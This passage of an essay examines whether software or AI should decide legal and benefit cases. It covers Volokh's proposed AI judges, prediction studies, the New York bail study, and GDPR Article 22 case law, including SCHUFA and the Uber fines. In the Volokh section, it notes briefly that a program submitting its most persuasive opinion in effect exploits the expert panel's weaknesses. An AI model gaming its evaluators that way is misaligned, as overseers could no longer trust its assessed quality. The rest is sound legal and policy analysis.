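Some would still want a person to apply rules even if software applied every rule correctly. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas argues against replacing appeal judges with software, even if it got the law right as often as they do. He does not object to giving judges software that helps them. He mentions the philosopher Onora O'Neill's doubt about whether an algorithm can ever fully direct its own application, which is close to the regress argument, but he sets it aside.

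His opponents judge a system by its results. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. He answers the complaint that the AI would not really be following the law by saying, "Rule-following is as rule-following does."

Tasioulas argues that the purpose of the rule of law is to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and plan their own lives, by publishing clear rules in advance and then applying them as published. He thinks a machine judge would weaken this respect in three ways. First, it would not give the right sort of explanation. It could reach lawful results for reasons that have nothing to do with the law, much as an image classifier he cites learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. A legal justification written afterwards would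 not help, because it would have played no part in the decision. Second, nobody would be answerable for the decision in the way a judge is, because a machine cannot commit itself to the law or stand behind a ruling. Third, the judge and the litigant would no longer be two people reasoning about the same law, each bound by it and able to follow the other's argument.

Tasioulas considers the reply that a system's designers are answerable for it. They are, but only in a general way, to everyone it affects, whereas a judge answers to the person in front of the court. Another reply is that real judges are often opaque too, and may invent their reasons afterwards. Tasioulas accepts that they fall short but says that human judging at least has the possibility of doing better. He also accepts that a machine's gains in consistency or speed could outweigh these losses, and wants people to decide this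 separately for each use.

His argument is much weaker for routine benefit decisions than for appeals. When a coded rule finds that Ruth reported seven days late, the office can show her the dates and the rule that produced the result. Tasioulas suggests that systems whose rules people can state in ordinary language might address his worry about explanation. An officer who decides from a file may never speak to Ruth, so the exchange of reasons that Tasioulas values is often missing even without automation. If she has the right to have a person reconsider the decision, as claimants do in Finland, someone will answer to her, but only if she requests it.

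The argument is stronger when a case is open to dispute. Ruth may want to explain why she waited six days after leaving hospital, or why her overtime was not really income, and to hear from someone who has considered what she said. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Suppose officers wrongly reject five good excuses in every hundred and software wrongly rejects two. If the officers stay, three more people lose their money, but all hundred have someone answerable for the decision. Tasioulas leaves open how to weigh that accountability against the extra mistakes.

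## The case for handing over discretion as well

Some people would let software decide both whether Ruth was late and whether her reason was good enough. They argue that officials and judges make so many mistakes when they use their judgement that a formula or an AI system would treat people better overall, even where the law leaves the answer open.

### Noise and formulas

Ruth's result may depend on which officer opens her file. An officer who has had an operation may find six days at home reasonable, while another may think she could still have telephoned. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation among judgements that should be the same. In one study they describe, researchers gave 208 American federal judges the same sixteen invented cases, and the judges all agreed to impose a prison sentence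 in only three. At an insurance company, executives guessed that two underwriters pricing the same risk would differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

Noise is different from bias, which is a tendency to err in one direction. Kahneman and his co-authors combine the two in a standard formula from statistics:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right answer is to allow a claimant 10 days after an illness, and three officers would allow 6, 10 and 14 days. They are right on average, so their bias is zero, but their squared errors are 16, 0 and 16, which average about 10.7. A program that always allows 8 days is never right, but it has a bias of 2 and no noise, so its average squared error is 4. By this measure it is more accurate than the officers.

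The measure doesn't show who bears the errors. The program refuses everyone who needed nine or ten days, whereas two of the three officers would grant ten days to a claimant who needed them. Consistency is also worth little if a program is very inaccurate, so the argument needs evidence that formulas are accurate.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies that compared experts with formulas on questions such as how well students would do at college. In almost all of them the formula did at least as well. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the expert in 6 to 16 per cent, while the two did about equally well in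 the rest. The experts' experience made little difference to how they compared with the formulas, and they did relatively worse when they had interviews to go on. An officer who talks to Ruth may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Some later evidence has been less favourable to formulas. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, but found that algorithms beat people on three other sets of cases. The gap was widest when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges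 and benefits officers seldom get that kind of feedback.

The near-tie is stronger evidence against complicated scores than against formulas in general. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS draws on more than 130 undisclosed variables, and courts have consulted it for over a million defendants. The same article describes a simpler way to predict who will miss a court date, which selects a few factors, fits a weight to each and then rounds the weights. Such a formula would be short enough to print on a form.

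### The New York bail study

Bail is a much closer example of using a legal power than predicting exam results, because a judge has real discretion over whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known study of whether an algorithm could make this decision better. They used data on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, including about 758,000 cases in which a judge had decided whether to release the defendant. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Judges released about 74 per cent of defendants, and about 15 per cent of those released missed a court date.

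The researchers trained a model on part of the data and tested it on other cases, including about 203,000 set aside until the end. The model adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. It used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race, ethnicity or sex. The judges had all this information and could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers.

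Judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Of those released, 56 per cent missed court and 63 per cent were arrested again before their cases ended.

However, nobody knows what the defendants who stayed in jail would have done. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the data include outcomes for only some decisions, and the decision makers being evaluated chose which ones. Suppose a judge jails a man with a short record because he boasted in court that he would run. The boast is not in the model's data, and most released men with short records came back, so the model would release him. A simple comparison would count that as a success for the model, even though nobody observed whether he would have come back.

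Kleinberg and colleagues began by noticing that outcomes are missing for only one of the two kinds of disagreement between the model and the judge, cases where the model would release someone the judge jailed. When the model would jail someone the judge released, the data show what that person did, and they could not have missed court if jailed.

They could therefore test the model by having it choose more defendants to jail from those whom lenient judges had released. New York courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance within a courthouse and a period, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the most lenient fifth of judges, who released about 83 per cent of defendants, and had the model choose the riskiest first. Compared with these judges, the next fifth jailed about 7 more defendants in every 100 and had about 10 per cent fewer missed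 court dates. The model could have achieved the same reduction by jailing roughly half as many extra people.

Replacing judges entirely with the model would also release some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate whether those people would have missed court. They assumed that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. For every 1,000 defendants, judges jailed about 260, and about 110 missed court. In that simulation, the model could have jailed the same number with about 85 missing court, a reduction of up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, it could have jailed about 150, a reduction of up to 41.9 per cent, with no more missing court than before.

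These figures depend heavily on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar released ones, but the judges may have noticed warning signs that the data didn't record. When the researchers repeated the simulation with riskier jailed defendants, the gains shrank, but they disappeared only if the unrecorded difference was very large. The simulation also assumes that courts follow the model every time. When judges in Virginia received risk scores for sentencing and kept their discretion, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no robust fall in reoffending.

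Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges. The model reflected their general policy but not the influences that led a judge to depart from it in a particular case, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's mood. On balance, those departures had made the judges' predictions worse, which fits the account of judgement as noisy.

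Parole offers another way to check the missing outcomes, because most prisoners eventually come out. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* tested a model on New York prisoners who were refused parole and later released when their sentences expired. It estimated that the parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without more arrests, either in total or for violent felonies. But where nearly every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, there may be no released people to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a partial remedy, learning from the experts' decisions in cases where they consistently agree.

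### When the law does not ask for a prediction

Even a perfect forecast may predict an outcome other than the one that matters legally. In New York the two nearly matched, because the legal test was the risk of missing court and the model predicted missed court dates. Judges might still have jailed some people because they cared more about preventing violence. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that their simulated policy also reduced arrests for violent crime.

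Ruth's case depends on whether her reason was good, and nothing that happens afterwards will reveal the answer, so a program would have to learn from people's judgements. *Judging facts, judging norms* studies how to collect them. The researchers asked some people only whether a picture showed certain features, such as an aggressive-looking dog, and asked others whether it broke a rule about such dogs. The reported features implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule itself, and a model trained on the reports was harsher. To automate "good reason", an office would need officers to say whether each excuse was good enough, because a program trained only on who had been in hospital and for how long would be stricter.

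Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, asks how a computer might apply the American test for negligence, which compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably prudent person. Lawyers disagree about what the test means. Some readings base the standard on average conduct, others on a community's conventions or on morality, and one weighs the burden of a precaution against the likely harm. The average-conduct reading is easy to code, but few lawyers support it. Sheppard warns that people who want automation may adopt it because it is easy to code, and so change the law to suit the software. In Ruth's case, a program might classify six days as unreasonable because most patients report within four days of leaving hospital. But the typical patient may have had a milder illness, or a relative to make the call.

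Sheppard expects better technology to eventually make the more widely accepted readings affordable. He thinks one drawback would remain, because jurors apply the negligence test and replacing them with a machine would remove one of the ways ordinary people take part in government. The loss would be smaller in a benefits office, where no jury sits.

### Bias in past data

Criminal records reflect whom the police stopped and whom the courts convicted, as well as who committed crimes, so a model trained on them can reproduce old prejudice. Supporters of algorithms reply that judges aren't neutral either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the chance assignment of New York judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants. They attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to judges' decisions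 rather than to differences in risk.

Replacing biased judges with a biased score would gain little, so it matters a great deal whether researchers can correct the score. One approach is to change the outcome the model learns to predict. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions instead of arrests, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence. The researchers accept that convictions miss undetected crimes and crimes for which nobody is convicted. Using convictions also doesn't remove the influence of the police, who still choose whom to investigate.

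Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) correct the information that goes into the score. Suppose two men are equally likely to return to court, but the second lives where the police make more arrests and so has a longer record. An ordinary score will rate the second man as the greater risk. The researchers measure how much the information differs between groups whose members would behave alike, and remove that difference. In the New York data, this eliminated the discrimination. It also made the predictions more accurate, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. These results come from past cases, as do the simulations in which Kleinberg and colleagues reduced both missed court dates and racial disparities. A court that adopted such a score would have to keep measuring these differences, since policing changes.

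### The broken leg

Any formula leaves some facts out. Meehl imagined one that gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Cases like this, in which the rule or score omits a rare but decisive fact, are called broken-leg cases. For example, a bail judge might learn that a defendant with a low risk score has a one-way ticket abroad for the next morning.

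Experts tend to see too many exceptions to a formula. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which experts saw a formula's prediction and could depart from it. The experts generally did worse than if they had always followed the formula. Overrides need not be banned, though, because one can work out how reliable an override has to be to improve on the formula.

Let p be the chance that an override is right, A the loss that a right override avoids, and B the loss that a wrong one causes. The average gain from overriding is:

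pA − (1 − p)B

This is above zero when pA is greater than (1 − p)B. Adding pB to both sides gives p(A + B) > B, so an override pays when:

p > B ÷ (A + B)

Suppose the office's software has no field for hospital stays and recommends recovering £120 from Ruth. If she had a good reason, excusing her avoids a mistake that costs £500, as in the earlier figures. If she did not, the office loses the £120 and spends £5 on paperwork. The officer should therefore excuse Ruth if the chance that her reason was good is above 125 ÷ 625, or 20 per cent. If 30 of every 100 such overrides are right, 100 overrides save £15,000 and cost £8,750. If only 15 are right, they save £7,500 and cost £10,625.

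The office has to estimate p by checking a sample of past overrides, because an officer who feels 80 per cent sure may be right much less often. The threshold also depends on values that people dispute. If a wrong override would release someone who then attacks a neighbour, B is much larger, and the officer should need much more confidence.

Finding the unusual cases that justify an override also costs money. If reading a file takes £50 of an officer's time and one file in five leads to an override, the office spends £250 on reading for each override, and more than 60 per cent of overrides must be right to cover that cost. If only one file in ten leads to an override, every override must be right for the office to break even. On these figures, it is better to send officers only the files likely to contain something unusual.

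### A decision on one's own case

Some people would object to a score even if it were accurate. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, uses the term individual justice for the idea that a decision maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A score cannot do this. *Precision justice* describes how the tools in criminal courts compare information about a defendant with the records of people "like" them. A man with two missed court dates gets a high score because other people with two missed dates failed to return.

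Those who would hand over discretion answer that officials generalise too. An officer who thinks six days is a long time to recover is comparing the person with other patients. Nobody can predict whether a defendant will return to court without some idea of what similar defendants usually do, and a judge's idea may come from a few memorable cases. So in bail decisions, the choice is mostly about how carefully to compare the defendant with others.

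The reply is less convincing when a person offers a justification. Ruth says that she could not get out of bed for four days and that the office's line was engaged on the fifth. Whether this excuses her depends on whether it is true and whether it is a good enough reason, and the share of late claimants who lie does not settle either question. The officer may use experience to decide whether to believe her but still has to consider what she said, whereas a score calculated from a fixed set of fields cannot take her explanation into account. The objection is weaker against a language model, which can process her explanation, but if the model refuses her because letters like hers usually led to refusals, it is still deciding her case on the basis of other people's.

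### Agencies and AI judges

*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by the lawyers Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, argues that existing US law leaves agencies considerable room to delegate decisions to machine learning. Congress may give an agency power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Coglianese and Lehr think an algorithm can meet that test because its designers have to state its goal mathematically. Courts judge due process by weighing the interests at stake, the risk of error and the cost to government, so a more accurate and cheaper system may have a good claim to be lawful. Officials would still have to choose the goal, which is easier when the aim is to minimize missed court dates than when they have a power to do what is fair.

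Covilla proposes a narrower delegation. He would let AI exercise discretion where it depends on correlations and predictions, such as choosing which fruit sellers to inspect or where to send transport staff. Officials would still have to gather adequate information and give reasons, and the safeguards would depend on how seriously a decision affects people. He concludes that Spain's law on automated decisions allows this because it does not mention discretion. Under a non-binding Spanish charter of digital rights, such use of AI would need specific statutory permission. Estonia considered a bill that would have let coded systems choose among alternatives listed in internal guidelines. Critics complained that the bill left out machine learning and did not provide for decisions that need a human.

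Volokh (2019) takes the argument furthest in *Chief Justice Robots*, which proposes AI judges. To argue that the process behind an opinion should not matter, he imagines two of them. Judge Hal's programmers gave it legal rules and instructions for applying them, while Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. If expert readers find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh would choose Robby. This comparison works the same way for a precise rule and a vague standard, so discretion poses no special difficulty for it.

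Volokh calls the comparison the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. John Henry beat the drill, but Volokh points out that the railway could not hire a team of John Henrys. A benefits office would compare a program with its ordinary officers, not its best one.

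The panel evaluates judges by which opinions persuade it. An opinion can persuade readers and still be wrong, and a program that writes several opinions and submits the most persuasive has in effect searched for the panel's weaknesses. Volokh concedes that evaluators have biases and fall for fallacies, but replies that the people who choose human judges have the same failings, and that a panel cannot sensibly call a judge bad while agreeing that its decisions are correct. His reply is weaker for a program that makes thousands of decisions, since one undetected fault would affect them all. He thinks critics should focus on practical dangers such as hacking and litigants who exploit glitches.

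Volokh would first use a program as an adviser, drafting opinions for judges to correct. If the judges almost never changed anything, the program could take over the decision. He compares this to a law firm that checks every brief by a junior lawyer until it makes her a partner. Businesses could try AI arbitrators by agreement before any court used one, and he accepts that AI judges in the federal courts would need a constitutional amendment. Once a program was deciding cases, nobody would routinely check its individual decisions, so a broken-leg case would go unnoticed unless the program detected it or someone appealed.

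A persuasive program can still get the facts wrong, so Volokh would test its accuracy separately, on cases where decisive evidence later showed the organisers the truth. A benefits office could do the same with old files. For example, it could take claimants who, like Ruth, said they had rung the office and whose telephone records later settled the matter, and see whether officers or the program were better at telling who had really rung.

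## The case for a human in every significant decision, and what data-protection law requires

Volokh would let a program decide cases once expert readers found its opinions as good as those of ordinary judges. Others would keep a person in every decision that seriously affects someone, whether it applies a rule or calls for discretion, even if the program made fewer mistakes. They think an officer should look at Ruth's case even if it came down to counting 21 days, because she stands to lose £120 that she may need for rent. European data-protection law adopts part of this view but leaves organisations several ways to decide without a person.

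### Why a person should take part

One argument is about dignity. When the European Commission proposed a data-protection directive in 1990, it wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them. It argued that they lose that chance if a powerful institution decides only on their "data shadow", the trail of records about them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has similarly argued that a person, unlike a derelict house, has a view of the matter, which a court should attend to when it applies a rule to them. If he is right, an office can wrong Ruth even when its program reaches the correct figure, because nobody there considered her view.

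Supporters also want someone who can hear an objection. Ruth's form has space only for the date of the change and the new wage. She may want to tell the office that its line was engaged for two days, or that her employer entered the extra hours in the wrong week. An officer can ask which days she rang and check the call log. The officer may also realise from her complaint that the office has never considered some situations, such as that of patients on a ward with no telephone.

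Another argument for a human decision maker is that an officer who has to answer for a refusal has a reason to check it. In 1992 the Commission warned that the results of sophisticated software look objective and beyond dispute, so a human decision maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

These arguments differ on when a person must be involved. An officer responsible for a decision has to consider it before the office acts, whereas someone who hears objections can come in afterwards. Suppose, as in the earlier invented figures, that an office has 50,000 cases a year and a proper review costs £50 in officer time. Reviewing every case before the letters go out costs £2.5 million, while reviewing only the 3,000 cases in which people object costs £150,000. But if the software gets 2,000 cases wrong and only half of those claimants object, 1,000 wrong decisions stand.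 Officers who read every file could correct them if they noticed the mistakes.

Opponents can answer that making people wait also treats them badly. A claimant who waits six weeks for an officer to spend two minutes on a file gains little dignity. The case for a human decision-maker is therefore strongest where the officer really considers what the claimant has to say. Lawyers have had to work out how to tell when an officer has done so.

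### How Article 22 works

France's 1978 data-protection law barred public bodies and firms from making certain decisions about people based solely on an automated profile. The European Union adopted a similar restriction in a 1995 directive, and Article 22 of the GDPR has imposed it since 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. It applies to firms as well as public bodies. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union read this right as a prohibition, so an organisation that takes such a decision breaks the law unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains.

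In Article 22 of the GDPR, "solely" means without meaningful human involvement. If a person uses a score but really makes the decision, the article does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR does.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status. Examples include refusing a housing benefit, cancelling a contract and denying entry to a country. The demand for £120 also has legal effects, because it leaves Ruth with a debt.

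It is harder to say which other effects are "similarly significant". The GDPR's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims, mention the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data-protection regulators and the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, looked for a lasting effect on a person's circumstances or choices or, at the extreme, exclusion or discrimination. The regulators thought most targeted advertising would fall short of this, but they made an exception for someone in financial difficulty who keeps receiving advertisements for high-interest loans and might go further into debt.

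An organisation may take a significant decision without a person in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The Working Party read "necessary" strictly, so that automation does not qualify if the organisation has another effective method that intrudes less on people. The regulators' example of a lawful use was an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and might have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without first sifting them automatically.

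Consent is a limited basis for automated decisions, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely. A job applicant who must accept automated screening to be considered has little real choice, and the same is true of a claimant who depends on a benefit. Public bodies therefore usually need a law that authorises the decision, such as Finland's statute on automated decisions.

If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, which the Court of Justice took to include the same three rights. An organisation that uses an exception may therefore make the original decision without human involvement, but must provide human intervention for anyone who objects.

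Article 22 is stricter about sensitive information, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases the organisation needs suitable safeguards. The dates of Ruth's hospital stay are health data, so a program that excuses her because of her illness has to meet this stricter test, while one that ignores her illness needs only ordinary legal authority. A rule meant to prevent misuse of health data could therefore discourage an office from giving the software the fact that would help her most.

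### What counts as real involvement

The GDPR does not define human involvement, so the Working Party did. It wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If staff routinely apply automatic profiles to people and have no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The organisation should record how much people take part in the decision and at what stage.

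Under this test a system may recommend an outcome, provided someone reviews the recommendation and considers other factors. An officer who sees "recover £120" and clicks to approve it does not meet that condition. If the officer reads Ruth's letter, notices the hospital stay and decides that six days at home were too long, the officer has made the decision, even though the office still asks for the £120.

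Dutch courts disagreed over how to apply the test to Uber, the ride-hailing company, after drivers in Britain and Portugal challenged the loss of their accounts. Uber said members of its risk team had reviewed the fraud signals and decided to end the contracts. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted this as human intervention. In 2023 the appeal court found the involvement not much more than symbolic, and said Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its staff had. Both courts had evidence that people took part, but they differed over how much an employer must prove about what those people did.

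Override statistics alone cannot settle such a dispute. If officers change one recommendation in a thousand, they may be approving recommendations without reading them, or the software may be wrong only once in a thousand cases. To find out, someone has to decide a sample of the cases without seeing the recommendations and compare the answers. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but an organisation with such oversight still has to show, under Article 22, that a person made the decision.

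### When a score is already the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells it to lenders. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from the agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method, but called the details of the calculation a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

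A German court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the score itself. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender would owe one it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. Treating the score as a decision places the duty on SCHUFA, which has the information.

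The ruling makes it harder to call a system merely advisory. A benefits office could buy scores estimating how likely each late claimant is to be dishonest, and tell its officers they remain free to decide. If the officers refuse nearly everyone with a high score, the supplier may itself have made a solely automated decision.

But the answer depends on what customers do with the score. Suppose one bank rejects everyone who scores below 60, and another uses the same score as one item in an interview with a loan officer. The agency has taken a decision about the first bank's applicant and perhaps none about the second's, although it ran the same calculation for both. To know its duties, the agency has to find out how its customers use the score, and the phrase "draws strongly" does not specify how much reliance is too much. The Court also left the German court to examine whether Germany's law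 on credit scoring validly authorised such decisions.

### What people can ask to have explained

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that Article 22 covers. The Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that CK could not afford it.

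The Court held that the organisation has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. For example, CK might learn that the result of the check would have been different with no missed payment on record.

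Such an explanation is easy to produce for a coded rule. The office can tell Ruth that she would have owed nothing if she had reported her new income by 17 March. For a learned score with hundreds of inputs, many changes could reverse the result, and somebody has to choose which to mention. If an applicant learns that a higher income would have helped, but not that a recent change of address counted against them, the explanation is true but of little use for contesting the decision.

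Companies may still have trade secrets, but the Court ruled that they must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically refuse access when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did.

The explicit right to this information covers at least the decisions that fall under Article 22. A claimant whose case an officer really decided may therefore have a weaker claim to know how the office's score works than one whose case nobody looked at. Administrative law may help by requiring officials to give reasons, but private lenders and employers often have no such duty.

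### The Uber fine and the turn to recruitment

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber for decisions that it considered fully automated. CNIL, the French regulator, puts the fine at €824,990,000 in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026). La Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights association, had complained to CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands.

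The Dutch case against Uber covered 2018 to 2022. According to CNA's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), a report from Reuters, Uber suspended some drivers when its systems flagged them for taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. The Dutch authority said computers also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. It held that the decisions affected drivers significantly because they could no longer earn money through the platform. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

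Uber disputes the facts, telling Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority had calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. Uber said it would appeal, and Rijo (2026) reported a day later in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that it had appealed.

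According to CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so its decision gives little guidance on how much involvement is enough. For the permanent deactivations, the appeal may depend on whether Uber can show that a person reviewed them. If it can, a court will have to ask the same questions about authority and knowledge that divided the Amsterdam judges. For the temporary deactivations, Uber's strongest argument is probably that a short suspension is less serious than a refused loan. A driver who lives on each day's fares would disagree, and the Dutch authority sided with the drivers.

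Regulators are now turning to hiring. Spain's data-protection authority has issued a warning over an AI recruitment tool. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has chosen automated recruitment decisions as the subject of its joint action for 2027.

### The British replacement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations in Britain may now generally make significant decisions without human involvement if they provide safeguards, whereas in the EU they need one of the three exceptions.

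Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one made with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automatic evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

Article 22B keeps two restrictions. First, an organisation that uses sensitive data needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and if it relies on the latter, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law. Second, an organisation may not rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", which is one of a list of approved public-interest purposes for which organisations need not weigh the effect on the people concerned.

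Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. So a lender that could easily have a clerk assess every application may now let software refuse people, as long as a person is available to those who object. In effect, British law requires a person to hear objections but largely no longer requires one to be involved before the decision is made.

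Article 22D lets ministers declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. In principle, a minister could declare that a quick look at a screen counts as meaningful involvement, or that it never does. Ministers can add to the safeguards but cannot use the power to amend Article 22C.

The Act sets different rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example, to avoid harming an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity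 but never used it, although it would under the ordinary test.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, explains the ordinary test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), guidance that it updated on 31 March 2026 and still labelled a draft in June. It expects the person involved to:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
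- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants meaningful human involvement in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Staff who only type in the data do not count, and neither do the people who built the system, because they did their work before the case arose. The review has to come before the organisation acts on the result. In one example that the ICO regards as meaningful, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning.

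In its draft, the ICO counts an output as a decision only if the system has weighed up a person's information in some way, not if it has merely carried out a rule that people fixed beforehand. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the shop made the decision, not the till. But a lettings platform makes a decision itself when it judges from someone's rental history and payment behaviour whether they may rent an expensive property.

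This is close to the division that supporters of coded rules want, but it could leave Ruth with less protection. If comparing 21 days with 14 only applies a rule, a benefits office might argue that it made no automated decision and that she has no right to a human review under Article 22C. The ICO would probably not accept that argument, since it lists refusing a benefit and determining a tax liability among decisions with legal effects. But its example of an automated benefits decision involves profiling, and it doesn't discuss a benefits rule that checks only dates and amounts.

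The Working Party took a broader view and treated speeding fines issued purely on camera evidence as automated decisions. Its argument is the better one for rules like Ruth's, which were written without her circumstances in mind. The ICO itself accepts that designing a system is too remote from individual cases to count as human involvement, so it is hard to see why writing a rule should count as making the decision. The exception is a rule so simple, with stakes so low, that nobody would want to argue about it, as with the payment cards.

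### The European proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would rewrite Article 22 so that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if the organisation could reach the decision in another way.

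EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, objects that the first change would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two versions allow the same decisions, since "not unless" and "only where" are logically equivalent, but the wording could still influence courts. The Court of Justice has relied on the prohibition to read Article 22 broadly, and a company might argue that exceptions to a ban should be read narrowly while conditions on a permission need not be.

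The change to necessity would matter more in practice. On the Working Party's reading, a small lender with forty applications a week would struggle to show that it needed software to decide alone, because an employee could easily read them. Under the Commission's text, having an employee available would no longer prevent the lender from automating the decisions, which is why EDRi expects the change to give organisations much more freedom. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention after a refusal, so the EU would move some way towards the British position.

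Member-state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted the restructuring. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the change. The Council's draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision unless an exception applies.

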